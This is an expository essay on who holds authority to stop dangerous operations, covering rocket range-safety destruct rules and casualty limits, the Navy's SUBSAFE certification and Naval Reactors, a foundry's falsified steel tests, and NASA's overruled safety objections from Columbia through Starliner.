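NASA tested the Air Force's authority during the race to the Moon. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, an online copy of NASA's history of the Apollo launch sites, describes a dispute that lasted two and a half years. The range safety manual required every powered stage of a rocket to carry one system to shut down its engines and another to destroy the stage. In March 1962 NASA's engineers in Houston asked for a waiver for the Apollo spacecraft. They did not want astronauts to carry explosives to the Moon, where a stray signal or a bump during docking might set them off.

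The Air Force refused, and its range safety office proposed severe restrictions on Apollo flights if the spacecraft had no destruct system. In January 1963 NASA Administrator James Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed an agreement that confirmed the Air Force's authority from liftoff until a rocket reached orbit.

Adolf Knothe, the range safety chief at NASA's launch center, then tried to show that the spacecraft did not need its own explosives. He calculated that once the escape rocket had pulled the crew's capsule clear, blowing up the three stages beneath the spacecraft would also destroy its fuel-carrying modules. The Air Force worried that a spacecraft might still fall back onto the Cape. In November 1963 the two sides agreed on a destruct system for the service module, which held the spacecraft's main engine.

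NASA's managers reopened the question the next year, partly because of weight. The system would weigh only 120 pounds, but lifting it would take 1,700 pounds of extra thrust or a lighter first stage. In September 1964 the head of human space flight formally asked for a waiver, and General Leighton Davis, who commanded the Air Force's ranges, told the Cape to agree.

The range safety office resisted NASA's request, but a general eventually granted it. Even so, the most urgent space program in the country had to ask an outside body for permission, supply calculations and wait. Lawrence Mulloy, by contrast, could waive the constraint on his own boosters.

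NASA had a similar argument about the crew's safety in the first ten seconds of flight. Its launch officials wanted the power to abort a mission from the ground. The astronauts objected that the launch director might abort at a bad moment for them, and they won. The director could switch on an "Abort" light in the spacecraft, but the crew decided whether to fire the escape rocket.

### Lines on the map

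A rocket keeps moving after its engines stop, so an officer cannot tell from its current position whom it endangers. The range therefore calculates the impact point, the spot where the rocket would land if its thrust ended at that moment. As the rocket gains speed, this point moves far ahead of it.

*Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), a National Research Council study for the Air Force, describes two sets of lines that safety analysts draw on a map before launch. Impact limit lines mark the boundary that significant debris must not cross. Destruct lines lie inside them, to leave room for the debris to spread. When the rocket's predicted impact point reaches a destruct line, the range safety officer may end the flight.

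At the Cape in the 1960s, the officer first sent an arming signal, which shut down the engines and prepared the explosives. After a short built-in delay, a second signal broke open the tanks so that the propellants would burn up before they reached the ground.

The officer also needs a rule for a rocket that nobody can track. In 2000 the California range calculated an "amber time" for each launch, the earliest moment the rocket could have enough energy to reach the area outside the limit lines. If the range had no tracking by then, the officer ended the flight. "Red time" applied to a rocket that was going straight up when it should have turned out to sea. The tracking rule treats missing data as a reason to destroy the rocket, whereas on the Challenger teleconference missing data had helped the people who wanted to launch.

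The officer still has to use some judgment. Space Systems Command allows an officer to destroy a rocket that is flying erratically even if it has not crossed a line. Destroying a rocket early is not always safer, because breaking it up over a town could hurt more people than letting it fly past. Current federal rules for commercial launches require limits that avoid ending a flight when that would increase the total risk to the public.

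### Calculating expected casualties

A destruct system can fail, and even a successful command produces falling debris. Analysts therefore estimate before launch how many people the flight is likely to hurt. For one stretch of the flight, the calculation is

expected casualties = probability of failure × area endangered by debris × people per unit area.

The effective casualty area, as Lexaris' *14 CFR Part 420* calls it, is the combined ground area in which analysts assume that the debris would injure or kill everyone standing in the open. The Space Force defines a casualty as a serious injury or worse.

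Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of failing as it passes an inhabited coast. The debris would endanger 0.0001 square kilometers, or 100 square meters, and 50 people live in each square kilometer. The expected number of casualties is

0.01 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.00005.

Farther along, the rocket passes an island with 100 people per square kilometer. The rocket has a 0.2% chance of failing there, and its debris would endanger 0.0002 square kilometers. This adds 0.00004 expected casualties, for a total of 0.00009.

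Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules in the eCFR's *Safety criteria* limit a commercial launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, or one in 10,000 launches, so this rocket could fly. If the coast had 120 people per square kilometer, that stretch alone would add 0.00012 expected casualties, and the operator would have to change the route or the rocket, or obtain a waiver, before launching. The FAA also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million.

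Even with a numerical limit, people can argue about the assumptions used to calculate the risk. The National Research Council found that the Florida and California ranges used different computer programs with different assumptions. One Florida program assumed that a failing rocket could turn instantly in any direction and that nobody on the ground was sheltered. California's used unrealistically high failure rates. These choices overstated the danger, but managers eager to launch would have reason to press for choices that understated it.

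The limit also applies to each launch separately, so the total risk can grow with the number of flights. In 2000 the Air Force's limit was 0.00003. National Academies' *Background*, a chapter of the same study, worked out that 33 launches a year at that level would cause one casualty in about 1,000 years. The FAA expects commercial space operations to reach 507 a year by 2036, as Walsh, in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, reported in July 2026. If every one of them ran right up to today's limit, the expected toll would be

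507 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05 a year,

or one casualty in about 20 years. That is an upper bound, since many flights pose much less risk. The limit itself has also loosened less than it appears. The FAA's old rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed 0.00003 for debris and set separate allowances for other hazards, while the new one covers debris, toxic gas and blast together.

### Who can waive the limit

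Space Systems Command's (2022) safety manual for range users sets the same limit of 0.0001 for government launches, but lets senior officers exceed it for "national need".

| Expected casualties among the public | Who can approve a government launch |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.0001 | No waiver needed |
| Above 0.0001, up to 0.01 | The range commander or a vice commander |
| Above 0.01 | The head of Space Systems Command, after the range commander |

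The range commander can therefore accept up to 100 times the normal limit, though the head of Space Systems Command must be told of any risk above 0.001. If a problem comes up during the countdown, the range can grant a waiver immediately and document it afterward.

Commercial launches have a stricter procedure. The range and the FAA review a request for relief together, and either can veto it. The FAA can also halt a licensed launch before liftoff if it finds a danger to the public.

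For a government launch, the power to refuse before liftoff is thus much weaker than the power to destroy the rocket a minute later. A commander who refuses a launch does so because of a small chance that a seemingly sound rocket will hurt someone. The customer can reasonably argue that the mission is worth that risk, but few people make that argument when a rocket is heading for a city.

### Why programs accept the destruct command

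The officer only has to decide whether the rocket could endanger people outside the area set aside for it, and doesn't need to know why it went off course. To decide, the officer compares a moving point with a line that the rocket's owner saw before launch. The officer has only seconds to act, so there is no time for an appeal or a private meeting of managers.

The program usually loses little when the command is sent, because a rocket that far off course has probably failed its mission already. A mistaken command would be expensive, so the lines leave room for normal variations in flight. For Apollo, NASA gave the range a flight corridor wide enough to contain a normally working rocket 99.73% of the time.

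The National Academies chapter reported in 2000 that no launch accident in the US space program had killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch site worker. This record isn't due to range safety officers alone, since the ranges are on the coast and keep people out of the danger areas. It is hard to know how often the officers have used their power. doc.surf's *Range safety* counts about 450 failed launches out of about 3,400 at the Cape from 1950 to 1998, but gives no figure for how many ended with a destruct command.

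### Hazards that do not fit

Some hazards could have had a similar rule if someone had written it in time. A minimum O-ring temperature, agreed a year before the Challenger launch, would have given a launch official a limit to enforce. This limit would have been harder to justify than a destruct line because nobody knew at what temperature a joint would fail.

A stopping rule set in advance is harder to apply to fallout. Fallout can't be stopped once the bomb has exploded, so the limit has to apply to a forecast. The Safety Committee at Maralinga had such limits but agreed to the One Tree test even though the predicted fallout exceeded them. Refusing would have meant holding back a bomb that was ready, whereas a range safety officer rarely has to destroy a working rocket.

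Plutonium dust at Bikini and the daily doses at Mayak caused harm over weeks or years, with no single moment of crisis. No shift looked much more dangerous than the one before. A doctor can still use a dose limit to decide when to move a worker, but the limit doesn't determine when the plant should close.

A rocket can fail without crossing the flight limits set in advance. Challenger was on course until it broke up, and its crew was in danger well before the boosters threatened anyone else.

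### Automatic destruct systems

In a 2000 study, the National Research Council predicted that satellite navigation receivers would let a rocket track itself and determine when to end its own flight. The study's *Findings and Recommendations* said this could save money on ground equipment but called for more research.

Both ranges now have procedures for these systems. The safety office turns the mission rules and destruct criteria into a data file for the rocket's onboard computer. The computer compares the rocket's path with the limits and ends the flight if the rocket breaks them. Space Systems Command requires a mission flight control officer only when the destruct command comes from the ground, so an automatic system can remove the post.

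Since March 2026 all commercial launch licenses have come under a single FAA rule, known as Part 450, as the FAA (2026) announced. Under this rule, a flight safety system must abort the flight when valid data show that the rocket has broken a safety limit. Whether a rocket needs such a system depends partly on how many casualties to expect if it does fail. For the coast in the earlier example, this means leaving out the 1% chance of failure:

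0.0001 × 50 = 0.005.

Below 0.001, the operator may not need an abort system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, it normally needs one, unless the rocket has proved reliable enough to satisfy the FAA. Above 0.01, an abort system must meet a stricter standard.

Flight termination is still used. According to doc.surf, the most recent confirmed case in the United States as of February 2025 was the seventh test flight of SpaceX's Starship, earlier that year.

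An automatic system removes the risk that an officer will hesitate, and it does not need a radio link to the ground. But it can't detect a dangerous failure that its programmers did not anticipate, as an officer watching an erratic rocket might. If the file contains a bad limit, the computer will apply it exactly. The important safety decisions therefore move to the weeks before launch, when people choose the limits and check the file. This again gives the people running a program time to press for looser limits.

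A commercial operator must also appoint a safety official, who can examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director. The official only advises the director, who must address the official's concerns but gives the final approval to launch.

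## Requiring a certificate to proceed: US submarines and naval reactors

The US Navy requires a submarine to stay at the pier after a major overhaul until several officials agree that it is fit to go to sea. Their agreement leads to certification, a formal finding that the boat meets its safety requirements. This is the opposite of the default for a rocket in flight, which continues unless a range safety officer destroys it.

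The Navy introduced this rule after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The program that runs it, SUBSAFE, separates safety staff from the managers who have to deliver the boats. A second Navy program, which covers the submarines' reactors, has almost the opposite structure. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built it, made the engineers themselves responsible for safety and did without a separate safety department.

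### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines, which the Navy was building to compete with the Soviet fleet. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

A court of inquiry made 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations, but the Navy never established the exact cause. The Navy's best reconstruction is in Sullivan (2003), *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, testimony to Congress by the officer then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements. He believed that at least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. In his account, salt spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. As a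 last resort, the crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. If the others were no better, the boat had about

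3,000 × 0.14 = 420

bad joints. The inspectors did this work on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", which apparently meant that they could test only as many joints as the schedule allowed.

That phrase is good evidence that the schedule limited this inspection, but weaker evidence that the pace of Cold War building caused the accident. Sullivan also blamed poor specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, and some of these might have been just as bad in a slower program.

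He does not mention anyone who asked to hold the boat back. The yard knew of about 20 bad joints in a small sample but apparently had no rule that made such a result a reason to stop. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, the service had no true doctrinal guide to submarine safety at the time.

### What SUBSAFE covers

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification rules that December. The program's two purposes are to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can bring it back up if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE also does not cover whether the submarine can carry out its mission.

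For each class of submarine, a set of books defines the SUBSAFE boundary, which contains the parts that matter for keeping water out and recovering from flooding, such as the hull, the seawater valves and the ballast system. The SUBSAFE rules apply to everything inside that boundary. Because the list is short, the Navy can enforce the rules strictly, and a welder or a purchasing clerk can find out whether a job falls under them. But SUBSAFE certification does not protect against hazards outside the boundary.

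The Navy requires evidence about the design, material, fabrication and testing of every part inside the boundary. This evidence, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence, includes weld records, test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy will not certify a part without it, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

Requiring a certificate puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail, so a missing test is enough to keep the submarine in the shipyard.

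Three groups at headquarters share the work. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and finishing the boat. A technical authority owns the safety requirements and decides on any waiver. A safety office audits the shipyards, the contractors and headquarters itself. A NASA study of this arrangement, published in December 2002, found that program managers could not relax a SUBSAFE requirement or trade it for savings elsewhere, and had to send a formal request to the technical authority instead (NASA 2002).

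### One repair, step by step

Suppose a shipyard replaces a seawater valve during a year-long overhaul. The valve is inside the boundary, so the job goes through what the Navy calls re-entry control.

1. Planners write the instructions and someone authorizes the job before anyone opens the pipe.
2. The shop fits a valve made of certified material, after checking its markings.
3. The workers sign for what they did, and inspectors record the results of the weld tests.
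4. Someone independent of the job checks that the records are complete. The yard tests the valve, and its quality office signs the final certification.
5. Before the yard floods the dry dock, every shop must certify that the necessary work is finished. Technical staff can waive an unfinished item, but only with the approval of the yard's management.
6. The headquarters safety office audits the boat. It samples the records and traces at least three critical components in depth.
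7. The crew rehearses operations at the pier, without outside contact. Before this can start, the ship, its squadron, the shipyard, the program manager, the technical office, the safety office and the admiral in charge of submarine maintenance must all concur.
8. The boat goes out for sea trials. Officials then review the evidence again before they allow unrestricted operations.

If an auditor at step 6 finds that the record of a weld test is missing, they write up the problem on a card. The yard must resolve the more serious cards before the rehearsal at the pier. It can find the record, retest the weld, replace the weld, or ask the technical authority to accept it as it is. The program manager can support that request but cannot grant it.

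The program manager presents the whole package to the certifying official, with the technical and safety offices in the room. Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. If the program manager and the technical authority cannot agree, the dispute goes to the head of NAVSEA for an overhaul, or to an assistant secretary of the Navy for a new submarine. The boat cannot proceed during the dispute, whereas a NASA project could.

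### How independent the certifiers are

The separation was incomplete. In 2003, the deputy commander for undersea warfare was the certifying official for overhauls. That officer's directorate included the managers of the overhauls, as well as the safety and technical offices at the final presentation. The engineers with final authority over requirements were in a different directorate. For new submarines, the certifying official was the executive in charge of buying them, but in 2002 one admiral, Phil Davis, held both that post and the deputy commander's.

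Headquarters also does not audit work that keeps a boat in the yard for less than six months. The yard's own quality staff audit that work, and the fleet checks it. Headquarters has let some yards accept minor departures from the requirements on their own.

A program manager who wants to sail with a doubtful valve has to persuade the staff who protect the safety standard. Until they are persuaded, they can withhold the certificate, without having to prove that the valve will fail or find the courage to interrupt a countdown. Because nobody can use a submarine that lacks a certificate ("no certification, no submarine", in NASA's summary), the safety office also has some protection from budget cuts.

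People became careless despite the rules. By the mid-1980s, audits and a series of breakdowns had made the Navy worry about the quality of SUBSAFE work. Senior experts reviewed the program between 1986 and 1988 and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Challenger accident made the review more urgent, and the Navy has used it in safety training ever since.

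### Rickover's alternative

Rickover ran Naval Reactors for 34 years. He said of responsibility that "you may delegate it, but it is still with you". He wanted the engineer who approved a pump to feel responsible for that pump for the rest of his career.

The organization still works largely this way. According to Naval Reactors (2025), the law gives the organization total responsibility for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research to the disposal of old plants, including radiation control and personnel selection. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and is therefore still in office when the effects of many decisions appear.

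NASA's team also visited Naval Reactors and described it in a second report, NASA (2003). About 25 section heads reported directly to the admiral. One led a section for reactor safety and analysis, which had no special veto and reviewed proposals alongside the sections for valves, materials, refueling and so on.

An engineer who wanted to change something wrote a letter and circulated it to every section with a stake in the change. Each reviewer had to be satisfied with the whole change, not just the part in their own field. Admiral Rickover got a pink copy at the same time and could put the letter on hold. Engineers who still disagreed wrote a dissent, and Rickover decided. He required everything in writing because he believed that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments".

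The organization also kept its own representatives at the shipyards, usually 6 to 20 at each. They turned up unannounced on any of the three daily shifts and could stop an unsafe operation immediately. They worked for the admiral rather than the yard, and their leaders often returned to senior jobs at headquarters.

The joint test group for a new reactor had four members, drawn from the shipyard, the local Naval Reactors office, the ship's crew and the laboratory that designed the plant. Their decisions had to be unanimous, and any of them could stop a test. The crew had to pass an examination before the admiral personally gave permission to start the reactor for the first time.

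The naval reactors program expected its leaders to look for disagreement. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions before an important decision. The heads of the contractors and field offices spoke to him privately at least every two weeks. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they had less to gain from hurrying than the shuttle contractor at Kennedy Space Center.

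| | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | Flooding | A reactor accident |
| Who sets the requirements | A technical authority outside the program | The program's own engineers and director |
| Role of the safety staff | Auditing, with power to stop certification | Advice and review, with no special veto |
| Who else can stop work | The technical authority and the program manager | Resident representatives and the test group |
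| Who settles a dispute | The head of NAVSEA or an assistant secretary | The director |
| Main weakness | Auditors may trust false records | A director may make a bad decision |

The case for Rickover's model is that the people who decide on safety also know the most about the machine. At Naval Reactors, even the director of public communications had technical training, so an objection was likely to come from someone who understood the equipment and could propose a better design.

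But if the director approves work that the head of reactor safety opposes, the work goes ahead. By that test, the safety section is only advisory. Outsiders could not easily make up for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviewed new designs, and congressional auditors spent 14 months examining the program's practices in the early 1990s. They found no significant deficiencies, but neither body watched the daily decisions.

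For a shipyard manager, unlike the director, Naval Reactors is an outside authority that can stop work on the reactor or refuse to let it start. The engineering line regulates itself at the top, but it has strong authority to stop work by everyone who builds and repairs its plants.

### What the record proves

The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. After that, up to Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarines in the program's first 50 years.

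*Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate. Sullivan added that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but he did not name the cause. It is therefore fair to leave *Scorpion* out when judging the record of certified submarines. It should still count when judging the Navy's overall safety, because a submarine could evidently go to sea without a certificate five years after the program began.

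The improvement is too large to put down to luck if the old rate is the right comparison. At one loss every three years, the Navy would have expected

40 ÷ 3 ≈ 13

losses in the 40 years to 2003. If losses happen independently, the chance of seeing one or none is then about 1 in 40,000.

However, the old rate covers both world wars, when the Navy built boats and trained crews in a hurry, as well as the primitive submarines of the 1910s. Suppose that better boats and calmer times had already cut the rate to one loss every ten years by 1963. The Navy would then have expected four losses by 2003, and the chance of one or none would be about 9%, which is still low but makes the record much weaker evidence for SUBSAFE.

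It is hard to separate the effects of SUBSAFE from those of better submarine designs, because the program set some of the design requirements. There is also little evidence in the record about which part of SUBSAFE did the most good. Audits began in 1963, but the Navy did not set up the independent safety office until 1985, so that office cannot explain the results of the first 22 years.

Steady funding does not fully explain SUBSAFE's record. Submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years in the early 1990s, and by 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year. The certification rules survived these cuts, which counts in their favor. But a yard that delivers one submarine every two years is under less pressure to hurry than one that delivers several a year, so the record since the cuts does not show how well SUBSAFE would work in a rush.

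The reactors have an even better record. By 2003 the Navy had put them in 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years, meaning one reactor operating for one year, without what it counted as a reactor accident. If the true rate were one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of getting this far without one would still be about 5%. With the 103 reactors that Naval Reactors had in 2003, that rate would mean an accident roughly every

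1,800 ÷ 103 ≈ 17 years.

The record therefore cannot rule out a risk that most people would find alarming, though the true risk is probably lower.

Naval Reactors did not count the loss of *Thresher* as a reactor accident, even though the reactor shut down when the submarine most needed it. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but a submarine that is taking on water needs power to climb. When one program is responsible for the reactor and another for flooding, somebody has to consider how the two affect each other.

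Some of the credit also belongs to the technology. NASA noted that the Navy's reactors had large safety margins and gave their operators a long time to respond. A space shuttle or a flooding submarine gave its crew much less time. A program can learn from its early mistakes when they are usually small and slow to unfold, and Naval Reactors did so thoroughly, learning even from blown fuses and loose wires.

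### Thirty-two years of false test results

Bradken, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. Shipbuilders used the castings to make hulls. The Navy required tests to show that the steel was strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. When the steel failed, Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results.

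According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), Thomas did this for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy. The steel went to 30 submarines. AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts* dates the fraud from 1985 to 2017. The fraud therefore spanned the first 32 years of the Navy's independent safety office.

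A laboratory employee discovered the fraud in May 2017, after noticing that someone had altered test cards. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken covers a shorter period, from 2009 to 2017, and at least 50 batches of steel. The government argued that the company's internal controls should have caught the fraud. Bradken paid $10.9 million, and in 2022 a judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison. The judge called it a crime of "pride and ego", because Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

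SUBSAFE prohibited such steel, and several people had the power to stop a submarine that contained it. None of them could use that power, because their records showed that the steel had passed. An auditor who traces a casting through its paperwork will find a complete set of forms if whoever filled them in lied consistently. The shipyards checked the steel they received, but their methods did not damage the metal and so probably could not measure its toughness. To detect the fraud, someone independent of the foundry would have had to break a few samples.

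None of the 30 submarines has sunk. This is reassuring about the Navy's safety margins, but it makes the overall record harder to interpret, because some certified submarines stayed safe even though part of the evidence for their certificates was false. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk from the castings, and it will have to keep monitoring some of them.

### What the Columbia investigators noticed

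NASA began studying the Navy's programs in August 2002 and finished its report on SUBSAFE on 20 December, 43 days before it lost the shuttle Columbia. According to the report, NASA's program managers set their own technical requirements, which the Navy's could not do. In the forum where the shuttle program decided on changes, the heads of engineering and safety could make recommendations and appeal to their superiors but had no veto.

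The accident board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority, similar to SUBSAFE's, and NASA later tried to create one. In a passage that Goodin quotes, the board praised Naval Reactors for encouraging minority opinions and "bad news", and for making managers examine a question critically when nobody objected. In its interviews at NASA, the board found that dissenting views did not easily rise through the hierarchy.

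In May 2003, during that investigation, 15 senior NASA managers attended a Naval Reactors seminar on the Challenger accident. Naval Reactors had already put more than 5,000 of its own people through the seminar. NASA had no regular training of its own on making decisions that affect safety.

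## Overruling a safety objection: NASA since Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing the seven people aboard. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of a wing that a piece of foam had hit at launch, and NASA's managers had turned them down. NASA later created a formal process for taking an objection as high as its administrator, but the process doesn't give the objector a veto. At best, it ensures that whoever overrules an objection has heard it and has to answer for the decision.

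### The pictures of Columbia's wing

The foam was insulation from the shuttle's external fuel tank. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that it broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Cameras at the launch site recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for high-resolution pictures from Defense Department satellites to assess the damage. The managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the tiles would only need some repairs after landing. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere 16 days after launch, hot gas entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure.

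The managers' other evidence was poor. According to *NASA Cultures*, a set of essays on the agency's accidents, Boeing engineers predicted the effects of foam strikes with a computer model whose limitations they did not know.

Columbia's engineers wanted pictures of the shuttle as evidence and had not asked anyone to stop anything. Without the pictures, they could only say that they were worried. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly had at least been able to show his managers photographs of soot. The right to order pictures on their own authority would have helped Columbia's engineers more than a right to appeal.

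The foam problem went back to the first shuttle flight, in 1981. The designers had expected launches to damage some tiles, so NASA treated foam damage as a maintenance problem from the start. Before the Challenger accident, engineers had written years of memos about the eroding O-rings, but in her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan reports that she found no such paper trail for the foam and "no worried engineers". A better way of handling objections would not have kept Columbia on the ground, because nobody was objecting to the foam before launch.

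NASA's 1986 reorganization gave its head of safety a direct line to the administrator. But the Columbia board found that safety staff still relied on funding from the programs they checked, and that the shuttle was flying with thousands of waivers. A new waiver would hardly have stood out among so many.

### How an objection climbs

NASA eventually kept only part of the independent technical authority that the board had wanted. The technical authorities could rule on their own requirements, but the program and, above it, the administrator still decided whether to accept the remaining risk and fly.

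Under the rules in force until December 2025, a formal dissent could also go as high as the administrator while the work continued at risk. Such an appeal is of little use on launch day, because a launch can't be undone if the appeal succeeds.

Before a launch, NASA held a flight readiness review, at which the heads of safety and engineering signed a certificate along with the program's managers. In June 2006 the heads of safety and engineering both wrote on the certificate that they opposed flying.

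### The foam ramps on STS-121

STS-121, flown by Discovery, was the second shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. On the first, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a wind deflector on the tank. NASA then removed the deflectors. The most worrying foam left was in the 37 ice-frost ramps, which insulated the metal fittings that held cables and pipes to the tank. Engineers knew that cracks could form under this foam, but could not explain why larger pieces had not already come off.

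*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that the heaviest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible. A piece that size would weigh about an eighth as much as the one that destroyed Columbia, but it could still do catastrophic damage if it hit the wrong place at the wrong moment.

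When engineers tested a new design in a wind tunnel, a large chunk of foam blew off. The old design lost only a little foam in the same conditions, so Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, and the shuttle's managers decided to keep it for a few flights. Spaceflight Now reported that Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, had already opposed this when the managers approved shipping Discovery's tank to Florida, before the readiness review.

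NASA ranked hazards by likelihood and consequence. The ramps got the worst rating, "probable" and "catastrophic", which meant that engineers would expect the foam to cause a catastrophe within about 100 flights. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program manager, agreed with the rating and said the risk was therefore higher than he could accept on his own authority. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

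### Two votes against flying

About 250 people attended the two-day readiness review. Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board on 17 June, and only O'Connor and Scolese were against flying.

The opposition was wider than this poll suggests. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) lists a propulsion group from three NASA centers among the objectors. The group wrote that a catastrophic outcome "could easily happen in the life of the program". But the Marshall office responsible for the tank favored launching, and Gerstenmaier said engineers had argued on both sides.

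O'Connor and Scolese signed a form stating that they were "go" for flight, and added notes above their signatures explaining what they meant. O'Connor first wrote that he was "no go. Period," as he later described it to reporters. He then wrote that the agency had accepted the risk at the right level and that he did not plan to appeal.

O'Connor and Scolese both wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. O'Connor thought the risk of losing the shuttle was barely unacceptable, because the crew might be unable to repair a bad hole in the tiles around the landing gear doors. But he considered the risk to the astronauts' lives acceptable, because they could then wait on the space station for another spacecraft. The two men wrote in a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

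### Griffin's reasons

Griffin explained his decision to reporters on the day the review ended. The transcript, NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), shows that he relied most on the crew's ability to take refuge on the space station. Falling foam would not stop Discovery from getting there. If foam damaged the shuttle too badly for a safe return, Atlantis could launch to rescue the crew about 41 days after NASA called for it, and the station could support the extra people for about 82 days. Griffin said that without this refuge he would have had to think harder about putting a crew aboard.

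He also distrusted the rating. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of NASA's two shuttle losses. He wanted a better design, but a hasty change might make things worse, and cameras on this flight might show how the foam came off.

His last reason was the schedule. The shuttle would retire in 2010, and NASA planned about 16 more flights, mostly to finish the station. If he delayed now, he might have to fit six flights into the final year, when the pressure to take risks would be greater. He said the safety chief and the chief engineer "are not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future".

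The argument from past flights was weaker than it sounded. Suppose the ramps had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, which is roughly what the engineers' rating implied. The chance of flying 114 times without such a loss would be

0.99<sup>114</sup> ≈ 0.32,

or nearly one in three, so the clean record did little to contradict the engineers. Foam had also hit the shuttle on every mission before Columbia without destroying one. And the earlier flights had the wind deflectors that NASA had just removed. Engineers did not expect their removal to affect the ramps much, but they were relying on wind tunnels and models.

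The same figure supports Griffin's plan to fly only a few times with the old ramps. At a 1% risk per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle is about 3% over three flights and about 16% over 17.

His argument about the crew was better, though it depended on the rescue. Suppose foam had a 1% chance of stranding the crew, and a rescue would fail one time in ten. The danger to the crew from the ramps would then be

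0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or a tenth of the danger to the shuttle. But Atlantis would have had the same ramps, because NASA could not change them in time. If foam had crippled Discovery, that would have been evidence that the ramps were worse than expected, and NASA would have had to risk a second crew on them. O'Connor conceded that this would have been a tough decision.

### Did the system work?

The process largely worked as a way to make an informed decision. Hale recognized that the risk was too large for him to accept and passed the decision to his superiors. Griffin heard the objections in person and said publicly that he was overruling them. Several managers who remembered much earlier reviews said that people had spoken up far more than they used to.

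Classifying the risk as unacceptable changed who had to accept it, but did not constrain NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, or prevent the launch. Griffin said that everything his safety and engineering offices told him was "advice".

Griffin argued that if NASA flew only when everyone agreed, it would not need an administrator. That is a fair objection to requiring unanimity, but a veto for two senior officials would be a much smaller restriction, because Griffin could still have settled every other disagreement in that room.

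The votes do not prove that a veto would have stopped the flight. O'Connor said he voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level, and that he was not going to "lie down in the flame trench" over it. If his vote had been final, he might have voted yes, since it is easier to vote no when somebody else will make the decision.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The shuttle fleet flew 20 more missions without another loss before it retired in 2011. A safe landing was the most likely result of a single flight even if the engineers' rating was right, so Discovery's return is weak evidence that Griffin was right.

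### Starliner: an argument without a clear decider

On 5 June 2024, the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on the first crewed test of Starliner, Boeing's spacecraft for carrying NASA crews to the International Space Station. They planned to stay eight to 14 days. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them, and the spacecraft docked.

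NASA had already accepted too much risk before Starliner's crewed launch, according to the independent team it appointed in 2025 to investigate. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA approved the crewed flight without resolving this.

NASA also required the propulsion system to cope with two faults during the burn to leave orbit. Starliner's could not, because of a flaw from early in its development. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) notes that nobody identified the flaw until preparations for the crewed flight. The investigators partly blamed NASA's "hands-off" contract, which gave the agency too little knowledge of the spacecraft. Under such a contract, the technical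 authority responsible for a requirement may not know that the contractor has failed to meet it.

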